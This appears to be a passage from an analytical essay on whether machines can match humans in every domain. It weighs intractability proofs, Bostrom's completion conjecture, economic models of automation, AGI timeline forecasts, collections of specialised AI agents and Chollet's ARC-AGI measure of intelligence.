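Chalmers's evolutionary argument supports the same objection. Natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith answer that anything running on a computer is still a "logic system", one whose behaviour follows from rules, and that such a system cannot do what a complex system does. Jonathan Simon responds with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple, fixed rules. Any computer can run it, but one still has to run it to find out what the cells will do.

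Simon also distinguishes emulating a particular brain from producing an intelligence of the same general kind. Nobody can predict days ahead exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Chaos may prevent anyone from predicting what one translator will write on a given day, but a machine does not have to predict this to translate as well as people do. Simon compares such a machine to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce every nuance of a human drummer's timing but still made music.

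Jonathan Simon also reconstructs from Landgrebe and Smith's work an argument that people cope with an unpredictable world, and that a computer could do so only by modelling it accurately. They deny that their book contains this argument. Simon answers it by saying that people don't cope that well. No model can predict whether it will rain on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now, and people don't know either, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. A computer could follow the same rule of thumb.

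Their pessimism about conversation looks less justified now than it did in 2022. According to that year's edition, nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. The critics reply that ChatGPT can handle only what its training material covers, whereas general intelligence has to deal with new situations, such as those involved in looking after young children in a playground.

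### Impossible, intractable or only hard

A problem can be impossible, intractable or merely hard. The halting problem is impossible because no program solves every case, however long it runs. An intractable problem can be solved by a known method, but the time required grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. Computer scientists usually judge this by the worst case, so an intractable problem can still have many easy cases. A problem is merely hard if nobody yet knows how to solve it, as was true for sixty years of the algebra conjecture that the program EQP proved in 1996.

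The standard example of worst-case intractability is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check, or about 10³⁰, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If each condition involves only two variables, however, a fast method exists, even for very long lists.

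Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program for it exists, but argue that no one could find such a program in a realistic amount of time by learning from data on human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, coded as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ the set of behaviours that people might display in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

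Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The right side adds a small margin, ε(*n*), to |Bₛ| / |B|, the probability that a random choice would be human-like. If people might display 4 of 16 possible behaviours, chance is 25 per cent, and A has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success meets the same kind of limit. She has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

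The proof links this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Here the samples are strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. The problem is to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

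Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her task. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. She would run her method several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is almost certainly none. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for SAT and thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist. If they are right, Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method for her task.

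Van Rooij and colleagues also object to the combination premise. They argue that if engineers could quickly model each part of human thought, joining the parts would have to be intractable, because otherwise the two steps together would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. For broad abilities such as language and reasoning, they also object to the matching premise, because they consider these abilities too open-ended to model quickly even on their own.

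In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in this argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns from *every* such distribution, which computer scientists essentially already knew. It does not show that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn.

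Guerzhoy supports this by applying the same proof to other tasks. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, so the proof implies that learning to classify those photographs is intractable too. But a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial. Concluding that human behaviour is intractable to learn is therefore like concluding that a particular SAT problem is intractable without checking whether its conditions involve only two variables each, in which case it can be solved efficiently.

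Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves, and this alone rules out most conceivable distributions of moves. Learning methods can take advantage of such structure. The convolutional network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to the patterns in natural images, which would have given it no advantage on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy allows that nobody may ever find a design that suits human behaviour as a whole, but no one has proved this.

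Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that some human behaviour is unlearnable. A person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner without the key could predict the result. Guerzhoy considers this kind of example and calls it unnatural, since anyone can make a learning problem impossible by withholding the right data. Predicting people is also different from matching them. A machine with its own key can encrypt messages as well as any person, even though it cannot predict what a particular person will write. The matching premise is about performance, so it could be true even if human behaviour were unpredictable.

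Guerzhoy's reply refutes the proof but, as he acknowledges, does not establish the opposite conclusion. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, or that AGI is inevitable. A corrected proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and show that behaviour meeting that definition is hard to learn.

### One brain with every ability

The emulation argument supports a stronger claim than the matching premise. A person's brain can learn to play chess, translate, hold a conversation and raise a child, and can use these abilities together. A faithful emulation in a suitable body could do the same. So a single system with every ability is possible, provided that the standard in each domain is ordinary human competence. In the notation of the valid version of the argument, this is ◇∃*m* [∀*d* M(*m*, *d*) ∧ T(*m*)]. The domain-by-domain argument reaches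 this conclusion only with the combination premise. The emulation argument doesn't need the completeness premise either, because copying a whole brain doesn't require listing what it can do.

The emulation argument supports a weaker conclusion about expert ability, because no one is an expert in every domain. Emulating a chess champion, a translator and a surgeon would produce a separate machine for each domain, as the matching premise requires. Someone would still have to combine them to get one system with all their expertise.

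The emulation argument does not show that the methods behind Deep Blue and today's language models will lead to AGI, because those systems do not emulate brains. In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

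## If full matching is possible, will it happen, and how late would the last domain be?

The persistence premise, that people will eventually build whatever machines are possible, has to hold for every domain, including the hardest and the least profitable. Even if it does, it doesn't imply a date for full coverage, because AI could reach the last domain decades after most of the others.

### The completion conjecture

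In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) formulated a general version of this premise, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom counts a technology as possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

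He reasons that several routes usually lead to the same capability. Funding decisions affect which capabilities come first, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive anyway. They may come by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, the network that learned ImageNet in 2012 ran on graphics cards developed for video games.

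Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that people never manage to develop it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do, even though research in general continues. The matching premise already rules out the first possibility, so the persistence premise has to rule out the second.

The conjecture sets no deadline, however, so no stretch of history could refute it. If machines still trailed people at childcare in 2300, a defender could reply that research had not finished. The conjecture draws its support from a broad historical pattern of useful knowledge accumulating from one generation to the next. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as regions that stagnated or regressed for long periods. These exceptions count against the other half of the persistence premise, that people keep the ability to build what they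 have built before.

The lack of a deadline is less of a defect in a claim about the long run. Bostrom compares forecasting to following a traveller, whose position may be unknown after one hour although she will certainly have arrived after five. Someone can therefore be confident that machines will eventually match people at surgery and have no idea whether this will take ten years or eighty.

### Disasters, disinclination and prevention

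The condition that development does not cease corresponds to what Chalmers calls the absence of defeaters. He divides defeaters into motivational ones, where people don't want the result enough, and situational ones, where circumstances get in the way, such as a nuclear war that could set technology back enormously. He adds that nothing within AI research can rule out such events, so estimating their likelihood requires studying war and politics.

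Most defeaters would only cause a delay. If people rebuilt their laboratories a century after a war, the persistence premise would still be true. Human extinction or a permanent prohibition would make it false, but prohibitions are hard to maintain forever. A worldwide ban with a 2 per cent chance of lapsing each year would have only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Bostrom's reasoning about neglected technologies also applies, because a ban on AI research would leave the rest of science running, and progress in computing and neuroscience could make the banned research steadily easier to do in secret.

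Active prevention is under discussion in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published proposals in August for pacing AI development in the United States, and its member Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In November, the group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

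### Does the frontier reach the last task?

Research could also continue forever without AI matching humans in every domain. Korinek and Suh (2024) specify the conditions for this in an economic model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide human work into very small, unchanging tasks. For example, teaching economics includes recalling theories, preparing slides and working out what a student's question means. A new job such as prompt engineering only combines old tasks in a new way.

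Each task has a complexity, *i*, best understood as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform it. As in Moravec's landscape, arithmetic ranks near the bottom and walking over uneven ground much higher. Φ(*i*) is the share of tasks with complexity *i* or less.

A frontier, *I*, separates the tasks that machines can do from the more complex ones that still require people. It grows exponentially over time as computing power increases, so *I* = *I*₀e^(*gt*), where *g* is the growth rate and *t* is time. Machines can do a share Φ(*I*) of all tasks, which leaves 1 − Φ(*I*) to people. Whether the share left to people ever reaches zero depends on the shape of Φ.

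If task complexity is unbounded, some tasks always lie beyond the frontier. Korinek and Suh model this case with a Pareto distribution, which has an infinitely long tail. Each time the frontier doubles, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If the frontier grows at a constant rate *g*, the human share therefore shrinks at a constant rate λ*g*, where λ measures how quickly the tail thins. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the human share shrinks by 1 per cent a year. If the frontier doubled every two years, each doubling would automate about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks.

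If task complexity is bounded, some human task is the most complex, and automation is complete when the frontier passes it. The argument for a bound is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. In the version that Korinek and Suh simulate, the human share falls in a straight line and reaches zero after *T* years. They set *T* at 20 and 5 because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

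All their scenarios begin with machines able to do 60.8 per cent of tasks, which leaves 39.2 per cent to people. After 10 years at a 1 per cent rate of decline, the unbounded case leaves 39.2 × e^(−0.1), or 35.5 per cent. After 10 of 20 years, the bounded case leaves half of 39.2, or 19.6 per cent. The same calculations for other years give these human shares:

| Years from start | Unbounded, 1% a year | Bounded, *T* = 20 | Bounded, *T* = 5 |
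|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 29.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 32.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |

These scenarios differ in speed as well as shape, but they are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Suppose that complexity is unbounded but the human share of tasks halves every four years. After 19 years, people would have 1.5 per cent of tasks left, compared with 2.0 per cent in the 20-year bounded case. Machines would be about to take over the last tasks only in the bounded case, but an observer who had watched them take over nearly everything would have little reason to expect one outcome over the other. Even a very long run of milestones, from which one form of the domain-by-domain argument extrapolates, is therefore compatible with some tasks always remaining beyond machines.

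The emulation argument gives some support to the bounded case. If a computer could emulate a brain, no mental task that people perform would need more computation than the emulation. But this limit applies only if someone has the right program. Chalmers thought the main bottleneck in AI was software, not hardware, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to dates. In Korinek and Suh's model, the frontier rises at a fixed rate whether or not anyone finds the algorithms, so the model cannot show that anyone will find them.

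Korinek and Suh also offer a different reading of the tail, in which society chooses to reserve certain tasks for people, such as some of the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. Such disinclination would stop full automation, but it need not leave machines less capable than people, because a machine could match judges in tests even if the law barred it from deciding cases. Bostrom likewise notes that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

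An economy could go through most of the upheaval that people associate with AGI while machines still trail people in some domains, because wages can collapse before the last task is automated. Korinek and Suh treat tasks as complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. While capital is plentiful and many tasks still require people, labour is scarce and earns more than capital. Labour loses this advantage when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* and *L* are the supplies of capital and labour. With ten units of capital to one of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and in their example wages start to plunge even earlier, at about 83 per cent. In another of their scenarios, AI rapidly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail. Wages collapse, then recover from about the ninth year, once enough capital has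 accumulated to make labour scarce again.

### Matchable, but not worth the price

A domain may also stay with people because matching them costs too much. *Hurtling through 2026* considers whether AI agents can organise a birthday party for about twenty children, including invitations, replies, food and a cake on the right theme. Agents seemed able to do each part, but none had been documented doing the whole job. Perhaps they could, but only with more setup and computation than anyone wants to pay for at a child's party.

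Falling prices can solve this problem. If a machine cost 32 times what a person charges for a job, and its cost halved every year, it would match the person's price in five years. Development costs are a more lasting obstacle. Even if a machine were feasible, nobody would build it for profit if the trade were too small to repay the investment. A company that spent £10 million on a machine for a trade with annual revenues of £100,000 would need a century to earn the money back, even if it took over the whole trade and the machine cost nothing to run.

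The persistence premise has no exception for cost, so it would be false if nobody ever built a machine for an unprofitable domain. A defender could reply that research into other things might eventually make the machine cheap enough to build on a whim, as Bostrom expects for neglected technologies. A defender could also reply that a system built for larger markets might learn the unprofitable domain at little extra cost. This second reply assumes a system that can learn new domains, which a collection of specialised machines does not provide.

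### The wait for the last domain

If every domain gets a machine that matches humans in it, the time until the last one arrives depends on how many domains there are and whether the machines arrive independently of one another.

Take ten domains, each with an average wait of 10 years. Let the waits be independent and follow an exponential distribution, which means that a domain is equally likely to fall in any year, however long people have already worked on it. With ten domains outstanding, the average wait for the first to fall is a tenth of 10 years, or 1 year. Nine are then left, so the next takes 10/9 years on average, and so on until a single domain remains, which takes another 10 years. The expected total is

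10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 29 years.

With 100 domains, the same sum gives about 52 years. On average, machines would match people in the first 90 domains within about 23 years and take another 29 to match them in the last ten. Someone who extrapolated from the pace of the first 90 would expect the last ten to follow much sooner.

If a single discovery instead unlocked all the domains at once, the expected wait would be 10 years, however many there were. In an intermediate case, every domain waits for a shared discovery, which takes 5 years on average, and then needs its own further work, which also takes 5 years on average. The last of ten domains would then arrive after about 20 years on average, and the last of 100 after about 31. Whether real domains move together is an empirical question, and the answer can change the expected date by decades even when everyone agrees about each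 domain individually.

All these figures assume that the domains are equally hard. If one domain has an average wait of 80 years, the expected wait for the last is at least 80 years, however quickly the others are matched.

Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 95 per cent chance of matching people by 2050 in each of twenty domains. If the domains are independent, the chance of success in all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and the forecaster would need to be about 99.7 per cent confident of each domain to be 95 per cent confident of them all. The chance of complete success would be 95 per cent if the failures always occurred together, and zero if no two could occur together, because twenty 5 per cent chances of failure would then add up to certainty. The individual forecasts are therefore consistent with any joint probability from zero to 95 per cent.

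Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a very low forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* assigns separate probabilities to the steps it considers necessary, including 40 per cent for new reinforcement learning methods that do not have to work through experience in sequence. A commenter objected that this step might not be necessary. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, so an AI that learned as people do could acquire them well before 2043. Without that step, the final probability would be two and a half times as high. Multiplication is sound as long as every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasters often forget the second condition. Their results then tend to be too low, because if AI has already overcome several obstacles, AI research is probably going well and later steps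 are more likely to succeed.

### Forecasts of near-complete coverage

Forecasters seldom give a date for literally every task. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018, before large language models were in wide use, and received 164 complete responses. It asked when AI systems would be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 25 years for 90 per cent of tasks (about 2043) and 50 years for 99 per cent (about 2068), so respondents expected going from 90 to 99 per cent to take as long as reaching 90 per cent from 2018.

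These medians fit a long tail well. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 per cent of tasks, which left 78.5 per cent. For that share to fall to 10 per cent in 25 years, it has to shrink by about 8 per cent a year. At the same rate it would reach 1 per cent after about 53 years, close to the median answer of 50, and it would never reach zero. The fit is only suggestive, because the medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one respondent's view.

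Respondents were also more likely to doubt feasibility when asked about a larger share of tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted fifteen respondents' answers as "never" for 99 per cent of tasks, compared with five for 50 per cent. Answers also depend on the question's wording. In an earlier survey, respondents gave a median of 45 years for machines to outperform people at every task, but 120 years for every job.

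The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, defines AGI differently, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

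The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which is given an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or roughly 40 per cent, and it does not pass 50 per cent until the later 2050s.

Lifland and colleagues expect a more demanding milestone much sooner. In November 2026 they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They also thought that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition like Chalmers's "absent defeaters".

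| | What AI must cover | Standard | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 90% or 99% of all paid tasks | Typical person | About 2043 or 2068 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, with a cost limit | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Top human experts | 35–65% before 2028 |

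Different definitions explain part of the spread. The 2018 question covered physical work, which the institute's question excludes, and it set no limit on cost. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who argue about timelines are often talking about different events. To avoid this problem, FutureSearch compares only researchers whose definitions overlap on AI that can automate "most purely cognitive labor" at better quality, speed and cost than people. But definitions cannot explain why Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass top experts, the higher standard of performance, decades before the institute's panel expects it to surpass 90th-percentile professionals.

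One reason for the difference is that new evidence came in after the institute's survey closed in May. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, still reported little change in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4 per cent.

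The larger reason is how much forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development. In the earlier example of ten independent domains with average waits of 10 years, if one domain is AI research and matching people at it makes progress in all the others ten times as fast, the expected wait for the last domain falls from 29 years to about 12. With 100 domains, it falls from 52 years to about 14. Few domains then lag far behind AI research, so the date of the last one depends mainly on when machines match people at AI research.

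Small disagreements about this acceleration therefore produce large disagreements about dates. Mowshowitz, who thinks forecasters were right to shorten their timelines, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the default. Recent progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, that experts had also been too slow, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. For example, experts in the institute's own survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had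 already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

But such results test how fast the frontier is moving, mostly in software. A forecaster could get that right and still misjudge how long the last domains will take. Faster AI research may do little to speed up progress in a domain that depends on clinical trials, on robots that wear out or on laws that have to change. In the example with ten domains, if just one domain gained nothing from the acceleration, the expected wait for the last would be at least 15 years.

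## Would a collection of specialised machines be generally intelligent?

Suppose engineers have built a machine for every domain, each as good as a human expert. The combination premise holds that they could then build a single system that has all these abilities and uses them together. The simplest way to try this is to add a dispatcher, a program that reads each task, passes it to the right machine and returns the answer.

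### A dispatcher plans a clinical trial

A task that belongs to one domain is easy to dispatch. A contract in Portuguese goes to the translation program and a chess position to the chess program. But a lot of work isn't already divided by domain. A drug company might ask the system to plan a clinical trial of a new pill for high blood pressure, and want to finish recruiting patients within a year. The dispatcher can call on specialist programs for pharmacology, statistics and recruitment, among others.

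The number of patients the statistics program calculates for the trial depends on how well the pill is likely to work, so the dispatcher has to use the pharmacology program first. Suppose that program predicts that the pill will lower blood pressure by 5 units more than a placebo does. With the usual statistical settings, each of the trial's two groups needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² patients, where δ is the expected difference, here 5, and σ is the standard deviation of patients' readings. If σ is 15, that makes 142 patients per group, or 284 in all. The recruitment program estimates that the hospitals can enrol 20 a month, so recruiting would take just over 14 months, which is too long.

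The recruitment program then proposes admitting patients with weak kidneys, which would raise enrolment to 30 a month and fill the trial in under 10 months. As recruitment advice, this is good. But the kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so these patients may need a lower dose. If the dose is lowered for everyone and the expected effect falls to 4 units, the trial needs 442 patients. At 30 a month, recruiting them takes almost 15 months, longer than under the original plan. To discover this, the dispatcher has to recognise that the pharmacology program must also check a change in who may join the trial, even though there is nothing about doses in the recruitment program's answer.

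A simpler dispatcher could send every proposal to every specialist and have each one check whether it matters. That would probably catch the kidney problem, but the pharmacology program would have to work out what a sentence about recruitment implies for dosing, so the specialists would need some of the breadth that the dispatcher lacks. Someone would also have to choose between accepting the delay, paying for more hospitals and running a smaller trial that is more likely to miss a real effect, and no single specialist can weigh these options against each other.

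A defender of the combination premise can reply that coordinating experts is also a human domain, since project managers do it for a living, and so, by the matching premise, some machine can match people at it. This reply is legitimate, but it makes one of the "specialists" a generalist. Evidence that machines can match people at chess or translation is not evidence that they can match a project manager.

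### Services that build other services

In an influential defence of collections, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that general capability could come from a growing set of AI services instead of a single artificial mind. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program is a service, whereas an agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely is not.

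Drexler's set of services can grow because research and development also consists of tasks that AI can automate. If the clinical trial needed a specialist in doses for newborns and none existed, a development service would produce one. In his January 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence", and that "comprehensive" in his name for the system serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

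This is a good answer to the objection that a collection will eventually meet a task for which it has no specialist. But it also shows that the general part of the collection is the service that develops new services. Human researchers who build a service have to define the problem, state an objective and search for a program that meets it. A development service that could do all this for any human task could learn any human task, and without it the other services would have only the skills they already had. Drexler's disagreement with people who expect AGI to be a single agent is therefore mostly about how a general system would be organised. Either organisation would be enough for the domain-by-domain argument, which concerns only what machines can do.

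### The patchwork hypothesis

Six years later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argued that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of cooperating agents, each of which falls short of AGI. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people can routinely perform. Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, has agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results.

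Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an economic reason to expect such systems. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists and for software that routes work to them. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier to connect the parts. General capability could then build up gradually as agents acquire skills, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, because agents could find and buy each other's skills in a market.

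Proponents compare networks of specialised machines to companies and research institutes, which solve problems that no individual member could. But the members of a research institute are people, who can already understand a colleague's question, notice when a request makes no sense and learn a new job. An institute whose statistician could do nothing but statistics would have trouble planning a trial. Markets are a better precedent, because prices coordinate strangers who know little about each other's work. But buyers still need to know what they want and whether they got it.

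The boundary of a patchwork is also hard to draw. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, some of whom may be human. They concede that this arguably makes patchwork AGI trivial, since almost any collection becomes general if it can call on a person. They answer that a network that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. That sense is too weak for the domain-by-domain argument, because if the network hires a human surgeon, no machine has matched people at surgery.

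They suggest counting a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains. Oddly, the network would stop meeting this criterion if one member became able to do everything the network can do, even though the network's abilities would not have shrunk.

### Language models as dispatchers

Developers now routinely build dispatchers. A language model can call a search engine, run code, and delegate parts of a job to other models or to copies of itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the system's high scores to many complementary choices in design and training rather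 than to any one component.

All of Frieder's agents, however, run on the same open language model. Such systems divide the work by giving agents different instructions and tools, and the coordinating model is usually the broadest component. They show that a broad model can make good use of specialists, but they are much weaker evidence that engineers could have made a general system by connecting Deep Blue to a translation program and a thousand other narrow machines, which is the easiest way to picture the combination premise.

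### Errors at the hand-offs

Each time one part of a system passes work to another, something can go wrong. If every hand-off succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a job with 20 hand-offs succeeds about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰), and a job with 100 succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. A collection of specialists could therefore be unreliable on long projects even if each one matched an expert on its own test.

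These figures assume that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the job. If every failure came from the same cause, such as a misread request at the start, 98 per cent of jobs would succeed however long they were. Checking also helps, and human organisations rely on it too. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors in time for the system to correct them, the failure rate per hand-off drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and a job with 20 hand-offs succeeds 96 per cent of the time.

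But a checker has to be able to recognise an error. In the clinical trial, 284 patients is the correct answer to the question the statistics program was given, and another statistics program would confirm it. The mistake is that nobody updated the question after the dose changed. Catching this requires knowledge of the whole plan, so specialised checkers are worst at finding the errors that are most dangerous for a collection of specialists.

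*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that current models mainly lack coordination. On its benchmark of causal reasoning, leading models score at least 96 per cent on a measure of safety for questions about observed patterns, but between 20 and 75 per cent for questions about what would have happened otherwise. The paper predicts that neither larger models nor more training in reasoning will narrow this gap to within 10 points unless developers add an external layer that verifies and tracks the work. A single model that narrowed the gap that far without such a layer would refute the prediction. If the prediction is right, it partly supports the combination premise, because engineers can build a coordination layer. However, it concerns checks around one model, which is easier than coordinating specialists that share no knowledge.

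### Having skills and acquiring them

A collection can also receive a task that nobody foresaw. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, built his account of intelligence around this case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers who know the task in advance can give a system almost any level of skill at it by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A high score on a known task may therefore reflect the developers' intelligence more than the system's.

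Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking three quantities into account. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, including any knowledge its designers built in. Experience is the practice or data it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from what its priors and experience have prepared it for. In simplified form, the credit for learning a task to a given level is

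generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the tasks in the range. Suppose that two systems reach the same level at the same task, each starting with 10 units of priors. If one needed 10 units of experience and the other needed 990, the first gets 50 times as much credit.

By this measure, a thousand chess-style programs with a dispatcher would have almost no intelligence despite their thousand skills. The same is true of a gigantic table of stored answers. A collection that included Drexler's development service could do much better if the service did not need enormous amounts of data for each new specialist.

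Whether intelligence counts as general also depends on the range of tasks considered. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do much worse at finding the longest route. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that "general" should mean general across roughly the tasks people can take up. People are generally intelligent under his definition, but not under Yampolskiy's stricter one.

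One can reasonably object that people mean more by intelligence than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses this doubt while accepting that efficient learning is one form of intelligence. An experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new techniques is still a good surgeon, and a hospital choosing a surgical machine has little reason to care how much training it took. If AGI means breadth of performance, a slow learner with enough data could qualify.

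Some domains don't offer enough data. If surgeons have performed a rare operation only thirty times, a machine that needs ten thousand examples cannot learn it from those cases. People also regularly learn tasks that did not exist a year earlier. A system that matches people at everything they do must learn fairly efficiently, at least in these situations, even if efficiency is not part of the definition of AGI.

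### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test with his 2019 paper (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in enclosed shapes. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles use only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that objects persist, so that people and machines can be compared fairly. They avoid words and cultural symbols. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

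People solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private test scored 97 and 98 per cent. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, scored only about 20 per cent, by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years, language models improved greatly on other tests but made little progress on this one. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5 per cent with systems that continued training on the examples in each puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were then the first commercial language models to make a breakthrough on the test.

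ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. Its designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes over each, and included only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. A system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent, but cost $30 a puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus.

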